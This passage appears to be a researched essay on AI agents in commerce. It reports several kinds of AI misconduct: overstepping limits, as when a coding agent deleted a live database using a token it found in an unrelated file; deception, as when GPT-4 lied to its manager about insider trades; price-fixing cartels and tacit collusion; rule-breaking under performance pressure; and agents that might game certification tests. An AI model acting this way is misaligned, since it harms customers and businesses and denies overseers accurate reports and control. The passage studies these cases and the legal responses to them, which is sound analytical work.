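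Petersson replied, according to TechFeed, that people can tell a video game from real life but nobody has established that AI models can. Fable 5.2's suspicions make this a practical concern. If a model treats ordinary business trouble as a sign that it is being tested, it may do the same in a real shop, and a real customer might lose a refund. But a model that suspects a test may also behave better than usual because it expects someone to read the logs. Awareness of the simulation therefore makes the results harder to interpret, but it doesn't show whether they make the model look better or worse than it is.

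Critics can also blame the instructions, and milder wording might have prevented some of the misconduct. An agent told to do whatever it takes, and judged only on its bank balance, might reasonably conclude that its owner wants it to be ruthless. But the pressure to win did not make misconduct inevitable, since Astra stayed honest in the same simulation and Opus 5.5 turned down cartels there about thirty times. An ordinary owner would probably not write "whatever it takes", but she might well ask for as much profit as possible and forget to mention honesty.

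The number of runs is also small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least as wide as 9 to 4 would still appear by chance in about one comparison in ten. The six cartels in six games are stronger evidence about Opus 5, but a model that colluded in only 61 per cent of games would have about a 5 per cent chance of colluding in six straight games. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation. It also sells software for running businesses with agents, and stories about ruthless AI agents bring it attention.

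TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* notes that the results do not prove Opus 5 would behave this way in a live business. Most published results from the real shops come from older models, so they can't show whether Opus 5 would either.

### Pressure and performance targets

Other researchers have found similar conduct in quite different settings. The best-known early case is *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. They had GPT-4 trade shares for a fictional company. The company's manager wrote that it was in trouble and needed a better quarter, and GPT-4 struggled to find promising trades. A colleague then gave GPT-4 a tip about a merger that was not yet public. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

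GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs. In roughly nine out of ten of those runs, it gave its manager a false reason for the trade, and it usually repeated the lie when the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger. Nobody had told it to break the law or lie. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers changed one condition at a time. GPT-4 used the tip less often when they removed the pressure or made detection more likely, as the inequality predicts.

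*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), by Li, Fung and colleagues, tested more models on a wider range of jobs. In each of its 40 scenarios, the agent has a performance target that it can reach most easily by breaking a rule, for example by falsifying data. One version of each scenario orders the agent to deliver the result, and the other only gives it an incentive. The 12 models broke the rules in 1.3 to 71.4 per cent of cases, with nine of them between 30 and 50 per cent. Li and colleagues later asked models to judge such actions, and the models often recognised them as unethical.

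*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) simulated small companies whose agents had to coordinate along a supply chain. Many of the companies went bankrupt through ordinary coordination failures. The researchers then offered agents in financial distress tools for recovering the money, some of them harmful, such as access to illegal online markets. They also tested whether agents that use a web browser would complete an illegal purchase when the page hid what was being traded. The tests comprised 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions, and the researchers repeated them with 16 newer models in December 2026.

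Hollbeck and colleagues report that financial pressure can change which tools agents choose and how often, and that agents often relieved the pressure by harmful means. Such pressure could raise G, because a payment is worth more to a company it rescues than to a healthy one. It could also lower P if the company has little left to lose. An owner should therefore check an agent more closely when the business is doing badly, even though she has the least money for checking then.

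### Training on sales

In all these tests, the agents had already been trained, and their motive came from their instructions or circumstances. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to sell products and measured how their honesty changed. One model was from Alibaba's Qwen family and the other from Meta's Llama family. The models wrote sales pitches, and a third model, playing a range of customers, chose between competing pitches. El and Zou then trained the sellers on the winning pitches.

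Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. Models trained to win votes gained 4.9 per cent in vote share and produced 22.3 per cent more disinformation. On social media posts, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent. Deception increased in all three settings even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

The training rewarded winning pitches rather than lies as such, but some of those pitches contained exaggerations, so exaggeration became more common. Training can make reward-seeking more common in much the same way. In the inequality, the training lowered c. A company that keeps retraining its sales agent on whatever sold best could make it exaggerate more without noticing. The size of the effect in real markets is uncertain, because both the customers and the judges of honesty were AI models, and real customers may stop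 buying if they discover a lie.

### People who let a machine cheat for them

Sometimes the owner wants the agent to lie. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). In the basic task, a participant rolls a die and reports the number, and higher numbers earn more money.

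About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the number themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for what to report. In another version, they only set a goal for the machine, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and the honest share fell to between 12 and 16 per cent. They never had to write down a lie or decide exactly what it would be.

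An instruction to maximise a shop's bank balance is a goal of the same kind. The owner can hope the agent will cut corners and still feel that she never asked it to. She may also be less inclined to read the emails, since doing so would make it harder to claim ignorance.

Köbis and colleagues also compared AI models with human helpers. When instructed to cheat as much as possible, the humans complied only 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models, which included GPT-4, complied in more than half of cases. An employer who wants staff to cheat has to find people willing to do it, and any of them may refuse or tell others, but an agent that always complied would remove that obstacle.

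Warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance with dishonest requests, but general appeals to ethics did little. The most effective warning was a specific ban on misreporting, placed in the user's own instructions. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent would be an order never to quote a price that no supplier has offered. However, the owner would have to write that order, and the owner profits from the false quotes.

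## How pricing agents come to collude

Agents in Vending-Bench Arena colluded explicitly by forming cartels over email, where anyone who read the messages could see the agreement. Pricing agents can also keep prices above the competitive level just by watching and responding to each other's prices, which economists call tacit collusion. Customers pay more in both cases, but with tacit collusion there is no agreement for a court to find.

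### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two shops compete for 100 possible customers a day, selling similar drinks that cost them $1 each. Some customers prefer one shop's drink, and some buy nothing if prices are high. If each shop charges what is best for it given the other's price, both charge $1.47 and earn $22.30 a day. Economists call this the Nash equilibrium and use it as the competitive benchmark. A single company that owned both shops would charge about $1.92 and earn $33.75 a day from each.

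When both charge $1.92, either shop can cut its price to $1.66 and earn $41.20 that day. If the shops met only once, neither could trust the other to keep the price up. But they meet every day, and the other shop can respond. In the simplest model, it charges the competitive price forever after. Four symbols describe the choice:

- πC is a shop's profit per period while both keep the high price ($33.75).
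- πD is its profit in the period when it undercuts ($41.20).
- πN is its profit per period at the competitive price ($22.30).
- δ, the discount factor, is what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth today, between 0 and 1.

Keeping the high price is worth πC + δπC + δ²πC and so on, which adds up to πC/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth πD + δπN/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

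δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN)

For the two shops, this is 7.45 divided by 18.90, or 0.39. A shop that sets prices daily has a δ close to 1, because a dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much as a dollar today. Even with a δ of 0.95, keeping the high price is worth $675 and undercutting is worth about $465.

Undercutting is more tempting when there are more sellers, because there are more customers to take. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a four-seller version of this market, in which a seller can raise its profit by 70 per cent for one period by undercutting, and δ must be at least 0.54 for collusion to last.

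A high price can last when the condition holds, but sellers must first reach that price. Many prices satisfy the condition, and sellers who can't talk must settle on one and guess how the others would respond to a price cut. People find this hard. In early laboratory experiments, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four or more, though some later experiments found more collusion.

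### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs could solve this problem in the two-shop market. They used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation, meaning the pair of prices from the previous period, and a column for every price it can charge. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry is the program's estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation.

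After each period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the program chose, π is the profit it made, and s′ is the situation that followed. The last term is the highest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new experience gets.

For example, suppose a program's estimate for undercutting is $600. It undercuts and earns $41.20, but the best entry in the situation that follows is only $520. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (41.20 + 0.95 × 520), or about $590. The program made more money that day, but its estimate for undercutting fell because of the situation it led to.

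The programs start by choosing prices at random and do so less and less over time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They ended a session once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods, and measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − πN) / (πM − πN)

πM is the profit per shop at the monopoly price, so Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across the settings, the programs reached between 0.70 and 0.90. In one representative setting, Δ was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could not send each other messages.

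High profits could also mean that the programs had not learned that undercutting was profitable. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging $1.78, the other program cut its price to about $1.54 in response. Both then raised their prices again, usually within five to seven periods. This punishment is milder than the permanent price war in the simple model, but the forced cut still lowered the first program's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

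### Slow learning and accidental high prices

With mid-range settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years, charging random prices for much of that time. Calvano and colleagues chose programs that learn slowly by design and call the time scale an open issue, though they note that prices start to rise much earlier. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulated rival might not behave like the real one.

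Other economists doubt that the programs are colluding. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration, meaning that the programs stop trying new prices too soon. The paper also describes a distinction between genuine collusion, where punishment keeps prices high, and spurious collusion, where the programs have failed to discover that undercutting would be more profitable.

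*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how spurious collusion can arise in a simple game where each program either cooperates or undercuts. When the programs rarely choose at random, they tend to make the same choice at the same time, so each gets little data on what it would gain by undercutting alone. In one example, the programs would have to choose at random about 70 per cent of the time to guarantee that they learn to compete, which is far more than is usual in practice.

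The updating rule contributes to the high prices, since a Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations in which Asker and colleagues traced the high prices to this rule. It also cites a proof that the high prices disappear if the programs update their estimates for every price each period, using what each price would have earned. To do that, a shop would have to estimate its sales at prices it never charged.

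Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that poor learning alone does not explain the high prices in their own market. When they made the programs give little weight to future profits, with a discount factor δ of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a rival for cutting its price, also earned little more than the competitive profit. Patience and memory should have mattered much less if poor learning were the only cause.

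High prices are likely to last longer when a program successfully punishes rivals than when it overlooks a profitable price cut, because the company has a reason to fix only the oversight. Customers are no better off when the cause is an oversight, though, and banning punishment would not help them in that case.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Slow learning is less of a problem for language models because they start with some knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same two-shop market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. It wasn't told how demand worked or that its rival was an AI, and it was given no instructions about colluding.

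Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first repeated this priority with an instruction not to do anything that would "undermine profitability". The second included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Over 21 runs each, both versions produced prices above the competitive level. The average price was $1.69 with the second version. With the first, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

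An owner could write the first version without meaning any harm. She might also ask the model beforehand whether it would collude, and when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, the answer was no. The average price stayed at $1.69 when the agents were told to prefer earlier profits to later ones, even though this amounts to lowering δ and should have weakened collusion.

To find out why the agents kept prices up, the researchers read the agents' notes. Agents with the first version mentioned price wars more often, nearly always to say they wanted to avoid one. The researchers then went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the next price again. In 3,024 such trials, this raised prices by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

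This is good evidence that fear of a price war affects prices, but the effect is small. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, and the researchers also erased the agents' other notes, which may itself have affected prices.

The agents risked little by undercutting each other. Under the first version, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was only about 1 cent lower on average. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but it is much weaker than the Q-learning programs' response. When they paired the two versions, the agent told about undercutting charged less and earned more. At least part of the high price therefore seems to have come from caution that the other agent's actual response didn't justify.

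In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions, and found the same pattern as with GPT-4. The average price was $1.79, and the average profit was 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

### Markets where sellers use different models

In most of these experiments, every seller used the same program. Lee instead ran four-seller markets with low-cost models from four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

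| Sellers in the market | Average price | Profit gain (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 |

The figure for GPT is negative because its agents overpriced, not because they competed. In most of their markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sellers and customers. A regulator who looked only at profits would have missed the overpricing.

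Gemini opened at exactly $3.00 in every run and Claude at exactly $2.50. Sellers using the same model therefore started at the same high price without communicating, which solves much of the coordination problem that keeps people from colluding. Once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude rarely punished undercutting, responding to a new undercut with a price cut of their own only about one time in five.

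Putting different models in the same market did not reliably protect customers. The market that combined Gemini and Claude was more collusive than markets with only one of the two, and only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used the cheapest models at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models may price differently. A model that refuses to join cartels, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the Arena, can still match its rivals' prices.

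Telling an agent not to collude can lead it to raise prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a small DeepSeek reasoning model in the two-shop market. Told only to maximise profit, the model charged $1.67 on average and had a profit gain of 0.44. Adding an instruction to avoid even tacit collusion cut the gain to 0.19, but only because the price rose to $1.90 and sales dropped. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better.

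### Dividing a market between two sellers

Companies can also collude by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two language-model agents, each acting for a company, chose how much of two goods to produce. In this setup, which economists call Cournot competition, companies choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. One company could make the first good for $40 and the second for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. In all ten runs with these costs, each company ended up making almost only the good it could make for $40.

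Market division on its own is weak evidence of harm to customers. Here the agents split the market as a cartel might, but customers often paid less than they would have under ordinary competition. The price of each good was $100 minus half of total output. The agents often settled at about 80 units from the lower-cost producer and 5 from the other, which gives a price of $57.50. Under ordinary competition, they would have made about 47 and 27 units, and the price would have been $63.33. The monopoly price is $70.

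### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied how it affected stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what it costs them. In an early version of the study, Assad reported that adopting the software raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. A later version, which Harrington (2024) quotes, found that among three competing stations, margins rose only after all three had adopted the software.

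A 28 per cent rise in margin is much smaller than a 28 per cent rise in price. If a station makes 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise in its margin adds a little over 2 cents a litre.

Margins rose only where competing stations both used the software, which is the pattern tacit collusion would produce. If the software had simply predicted demand better, it should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors and at those whose competitors had not adopted it.

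But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how a station set prices. According to Competition Policy International, they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed abruptly within four weeks, which happened at about 20 per cent of stations. Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't, so the researchers relied on adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

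The study also can't show how the software kept margins up. It may have learned to punish price cuts, or it may have followed fixed rules for matching competitors. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay, who found that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, prices rise for all of them, even without collusion. The study covers pricing software from before language models, so it provides little evidence of how agents like GPT-5.2 would set petrol prices.

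### Why competition law struggles

American law forbids companies to agree on prices, but it allows a petrol station to match the price of the competitor across the road. Courts have been reluctant to punish this, partly because no judge can sensibly order a company to ignore its competitors' prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that the law could tolerate this because people are bad at tacit collusion, and that AI agents are better at it.

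Agents also remove much of the usual evidence of collusion. Human managers explain their decisions in meetings and messages, which can leave records for investigators to read. An owner who only asked an agent for profit has written nothing incriminating, and the agent's written reasoning may not reveal collusion either. The same researchers moved the DeepSeek model's profit gain from 0.01 to 0.78 by altering its internal activity. Other AI models then read its reasoning and could not tell the collusive agents from the competitive ones.

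The best-known American case is easier because it involves shared data. In August 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software used confidential rent and lease data from landlords to advise their competitors. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old, and accept a monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

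California and New York have gone further. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, bars companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools information from several landlords and recommends what to charge.

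None of this clearly covers the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment, because the agents shared no confidential data, coerced nobody and made no agreement. AB 325 might help a plaintiff start such a case, but the plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy.

European Union law is a little broader, since it also bans "concerted practices", where companies coordinate without a full agreement. A concerted practice still requires some form of contact between companies, and they remain free to adapt to what their competitors do. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat an algorithm much like an employee, so once someone has proved illegal coordination, a company cannot escape liability by blaming its software.

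British law has similar bans. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority fined an online poster seller for using pricing software to carry out an agreement with a rival not to undercut it. The authority can also investigate a whole market and order changes without proving that anyone broke the law. Britain is therefore better able than the United States to deal with tacit collusion, though investigations are slow and agents can change prices in seconds.

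American officials have warned companies not to rely on ignorance. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company that heeds this warning has to find out how its agent sets prices, which is hard to do by reading the agent's instructions or reasoning.

### Audits and certificates

An auditor can instead test what the agent does, using Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut as a model. The auditor puts the agent in a simulated market, makes a rival undercut it, and records whether it retaliates. This test would have exposed the Q-learning programs, but it might have cleared Gemini and Claude, which kept prices high while rarely retaliating. The auditor therefore also has to compare the agent's prices with the competitive level. That is simple in a simulation but difficult in a real market, because nobody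 knows exactly how customers would respond to other prices.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that agents pass a certification test before they may set prices. The tests would be secret, change often, and measure prices and profits rather than stated intentions. To pass, an agent would have to price close to the competitive level against many kinds of rivals, including collusive ones. The certificate would cover one fixed set of instructions and lapse if the company changed them.

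One objection is that simulated markets leave out too much, such as new competitors and changing demand. The researchers found that random changes in demand did not reduce collusion, but they did not test the arrival of new competitors. Another objection is that certification holds software to a stricter standard than people, who may match a competitor's price without asking anyone. The researchers reply that the law tolerates price matching by people only because it is hard to prevent and usually doesn't work.

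The practical problems seem more serious. A few words in the instructions changed GPT-4's prices substantially, so a certificate for a model in general would guarantee little. A certificate for one set of instructions would be more reliable, but a shop would need a new one whenever it rewrote them. Lee's results also complicate certification, since Claude's markets ranged from nearly competitive to nearly monopolistic depending on which other models were in them. An agent that recognises the test might also compete only until it passes. The researchers compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

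It may be possible to build agents that compete. When the researchers adjusted the DeepSeek model's internal activity in one direction, its average price fell to $1.49, two cents above the competitive level. Adjusting it in the opposite direction produced the strongest collusion in their study, and a company seeking profit would have reason to choose that adjustment.

### Published rules with penalties

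Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried to make collusion unprofitable instead. They reused the two-good market from Lin and colleagues' experiment with newer models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, pairing some with the same model and some with a different one. They did 90 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their instructions forbade collusion. In the third, a separate program watched the market and applied a published list of penalties, which began with a warning, rose through fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, and could end in a company's suspension from the market.

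Collusion stops being profitable once the expected penalty is at least as large as the extra profit it brings. Random checks on an employee deter misconduct in the same way.

| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Instructions forbid collusion | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Published rules with penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

Banning collusion in the instructions made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Penalties reduced collusion for every model and pairing. The agents incurred 427 fines over the 90 runs, so they did not simply read the rules and obey.

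However, the experiment measured collusion by how far each company specialised in one good and dominated its market, and the program penalised the same two things. The agents clearly learned to avoid fines, but customers may not have paid less, since a low-cost producer that dominates its market can be good for them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two companies at a time and that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

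Fines worked less well in the two-shop pricing market. When another copy of the DeepSeek model acted as a warden and decided the fines, the profit gain fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, a change well within the margin of error. Fixed, published penalties may deter better than one model's case-by-case judgment, but the two experiments also used different models and markets.

A real regulator would find it harder to decide whom to fine. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini usually pushed prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. A fine for pushing prices up would fall on the company that gained least from the collusion.

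## Who pays when a company's agent does harm

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. Anyone it harms has to find a person or company to sue and a legal reason why that defendant should pay. When a company with human managers uses an agent, the possible defendants usually include the company itself, the developer of the model and the firms that supplied the software in between.

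### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. Its programmers used Anysphere's coding agent, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway.

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. As PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing routine work on a test copy of the software when a login problem stopped it. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, which works like a password, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. A single command took nine seconds to erase the live database and the backups stored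 with it.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It had a written rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them, although the wording it later quoted covered only git, a tool for managing versions of code.

The next day, a Saturday, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the hosting company's side, Railway later recovered the whole database. The lasting loss was therefore mostly working time and business. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but the claims discussed here are hypothetical.

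### Contract

A plaintiff who sues for breach of contract must show that the defendant broke a promise and that this caused a loss. The rental firms have the simplest claim, since they paid PocketOS for a working booking system. PocketOS can't excuse itself by blaming the agent, just as it couldn't blame an employee. But its terms may limit what it owes the firms, as software companies' terms usually do.

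PocketOS could then try to recover the money from its suppliers. The table summarises Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| Supplier | Who bears the risk of lost data | Most the supplier will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere | The user, if the agent runs code without review | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
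| Railway | The customer, who must keep backups | Twelve months' fees |
| Anthropic | The customer | Twelve months' fees |

If PocketOS lost $20,000 and had paid Anysphere $60 a month, it could recover at most $360. Anysphere has made users bear the risk of its software's suggestions since June 2025 (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*).

These limits have exceptions. Railway's cap does not apply to gross negligence (extreme carelessness), and California's civil code stops companies from contracting out of liability for fraud or deliberate injury. The cap comes from Railway's terms for enterprise customers, and PocketOS may have signed different ones. PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic, because it used Claude through Cursor. If so, it could not sue Anthropic for breach of contract, but Anthropic could not use its own cap against PocketOS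 either.

Contract law also determines whether a company must honour its agent's deals. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for cases where the agent's action is legally attributable to the company. The grocery shop in the coffee example would therefore normally owe the supplier for all 300 bottles. If Cursor had bought extra storage instead of deleting some, PocketOS would probably have had to pay for it.

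A company can sometimes escape a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a technical failure. Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer had known, because the program only followed fixed rules. It found that he had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. This test will be harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because the agent chooses its own terms and its developer knows nothing about the particular deal.

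### Agency law

An employer must pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a human engineer at PocketOS had guessed which volume to delete, the rental firms could have relied on this rule. The rule may not cover software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, says that a computer program is a tool of the person who uses it and cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The user of a faulty tool is usually liable only for their own carelessness. A company that replaces an employee with an AI agent might therefore become harder to sue.

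The best-known case on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, when he actually had to apply before travelling. The tribunal thought the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

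*Moffatt* would help the rental firms if PocketOS denied responsibility for its agent's actions. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who relied on a false statement. The tribunal also found the airline itself careless, so it did not have to decide whether a careful company must pay for its agent's mistakes.

Some plaintiffs argue that the software's supplier is the legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a plaintiff proceed in July 2024 with a claim that Workday, which sells AI screening tools, had acted as an agent of the employers who used them. That ruling depended on discrimination laws that cover employers' agents, so it would be little help to someone suing Anysphere.

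### Negligence

Someone who has no contract with a company can still sue it for negligence. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused a foreseeable loss of a kind that the law compensates. A court could find fault with all four companies in the PocketOS case:

- PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and its latest separate backup was three months old.
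- Railway deleted data immediately when the command came through its API, the interface for other software. Users of its website had 48 hours to undo the same deletion.
- Anysphere advertised protection against destructive commands, but it did not stop this one.
- Anthropic supplied a model that guessed instead of asking.

Crane says every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits Railway did not make the choice obvious. If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by choosing a different token.

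American courts often compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the loss it would be expected to prevent. The judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < p·L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, p is the probability of the accident and L is the loss. Suppose adding the 48-hour delay to its API would have cost Railway $10,000, and there was a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken deletion costing its customers $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000, so Railway should have added the delay. It did add it within days of the incident, but American rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove carelessness.

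The companies could reply that nobody could have predicted that an agent would search an unrelated file for a token. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens. It argues that harm from agents that exceed their instructions is already foreseeable because of published incidents. Crane lists earlier cases in which Cursor deleted users' files, and these would help a claim against Anysphere. But the same cases also suggest that PocketOS should have been more careful. If a Californian court held PocketOS 40 per cent to blame for its own $20,000 loss, PocketOS could recover at most $12,000.

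Railway had a warning that didn't involve AI. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer asked for help after deleting the wrong database with the same command on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. If PocketOS could show that this exchange took place before 24 April, Railway would find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

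The rental firms have a bigger problem, because they lost money without suffering injury or damage to their property. American courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from local businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents away. Courts make exceptions for some special relationships, but the rental firms would struggle to show one with Anthropic, which had probably never heard of them.

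California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. PocketOS, Anysphere and Anthropic could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they did not cause it or that someone else was partly to blame. The law therefore doesn't make anyone liable who was not at fault. It has little effect on Railway, whose defence would concern its storage system, not an AI.

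### Product liability

In a product liability case, the plaintiff has to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but often doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. PocketOS could argue that Cursor should have had a control outside the model that blocked deletions until a person approved them. Anysphere, Cursor's maker, could answer that the product was safe when used with a token with properly limited permissions.

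American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed, but that case concerned a child's death. Product liability claims for purely financial loss also usually fail, and it is unclear whether lost data counts as property damage.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems supplied over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules cover earlier products. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful, and it cannot exclude this liability by contract. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers its foreseeable use and, as Blycha and colleagues note, its ability to keep learning after sale.

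The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer may escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence.

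None of this would help PocketOS, even if the same thing happened in Paris next year, because only individuals can claim under the directive and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The directive better fits another case Crane mentions, in which a Cursor user asked the agent to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation and personal files. That user could claim for the lost personal data, unless a free backup existed.

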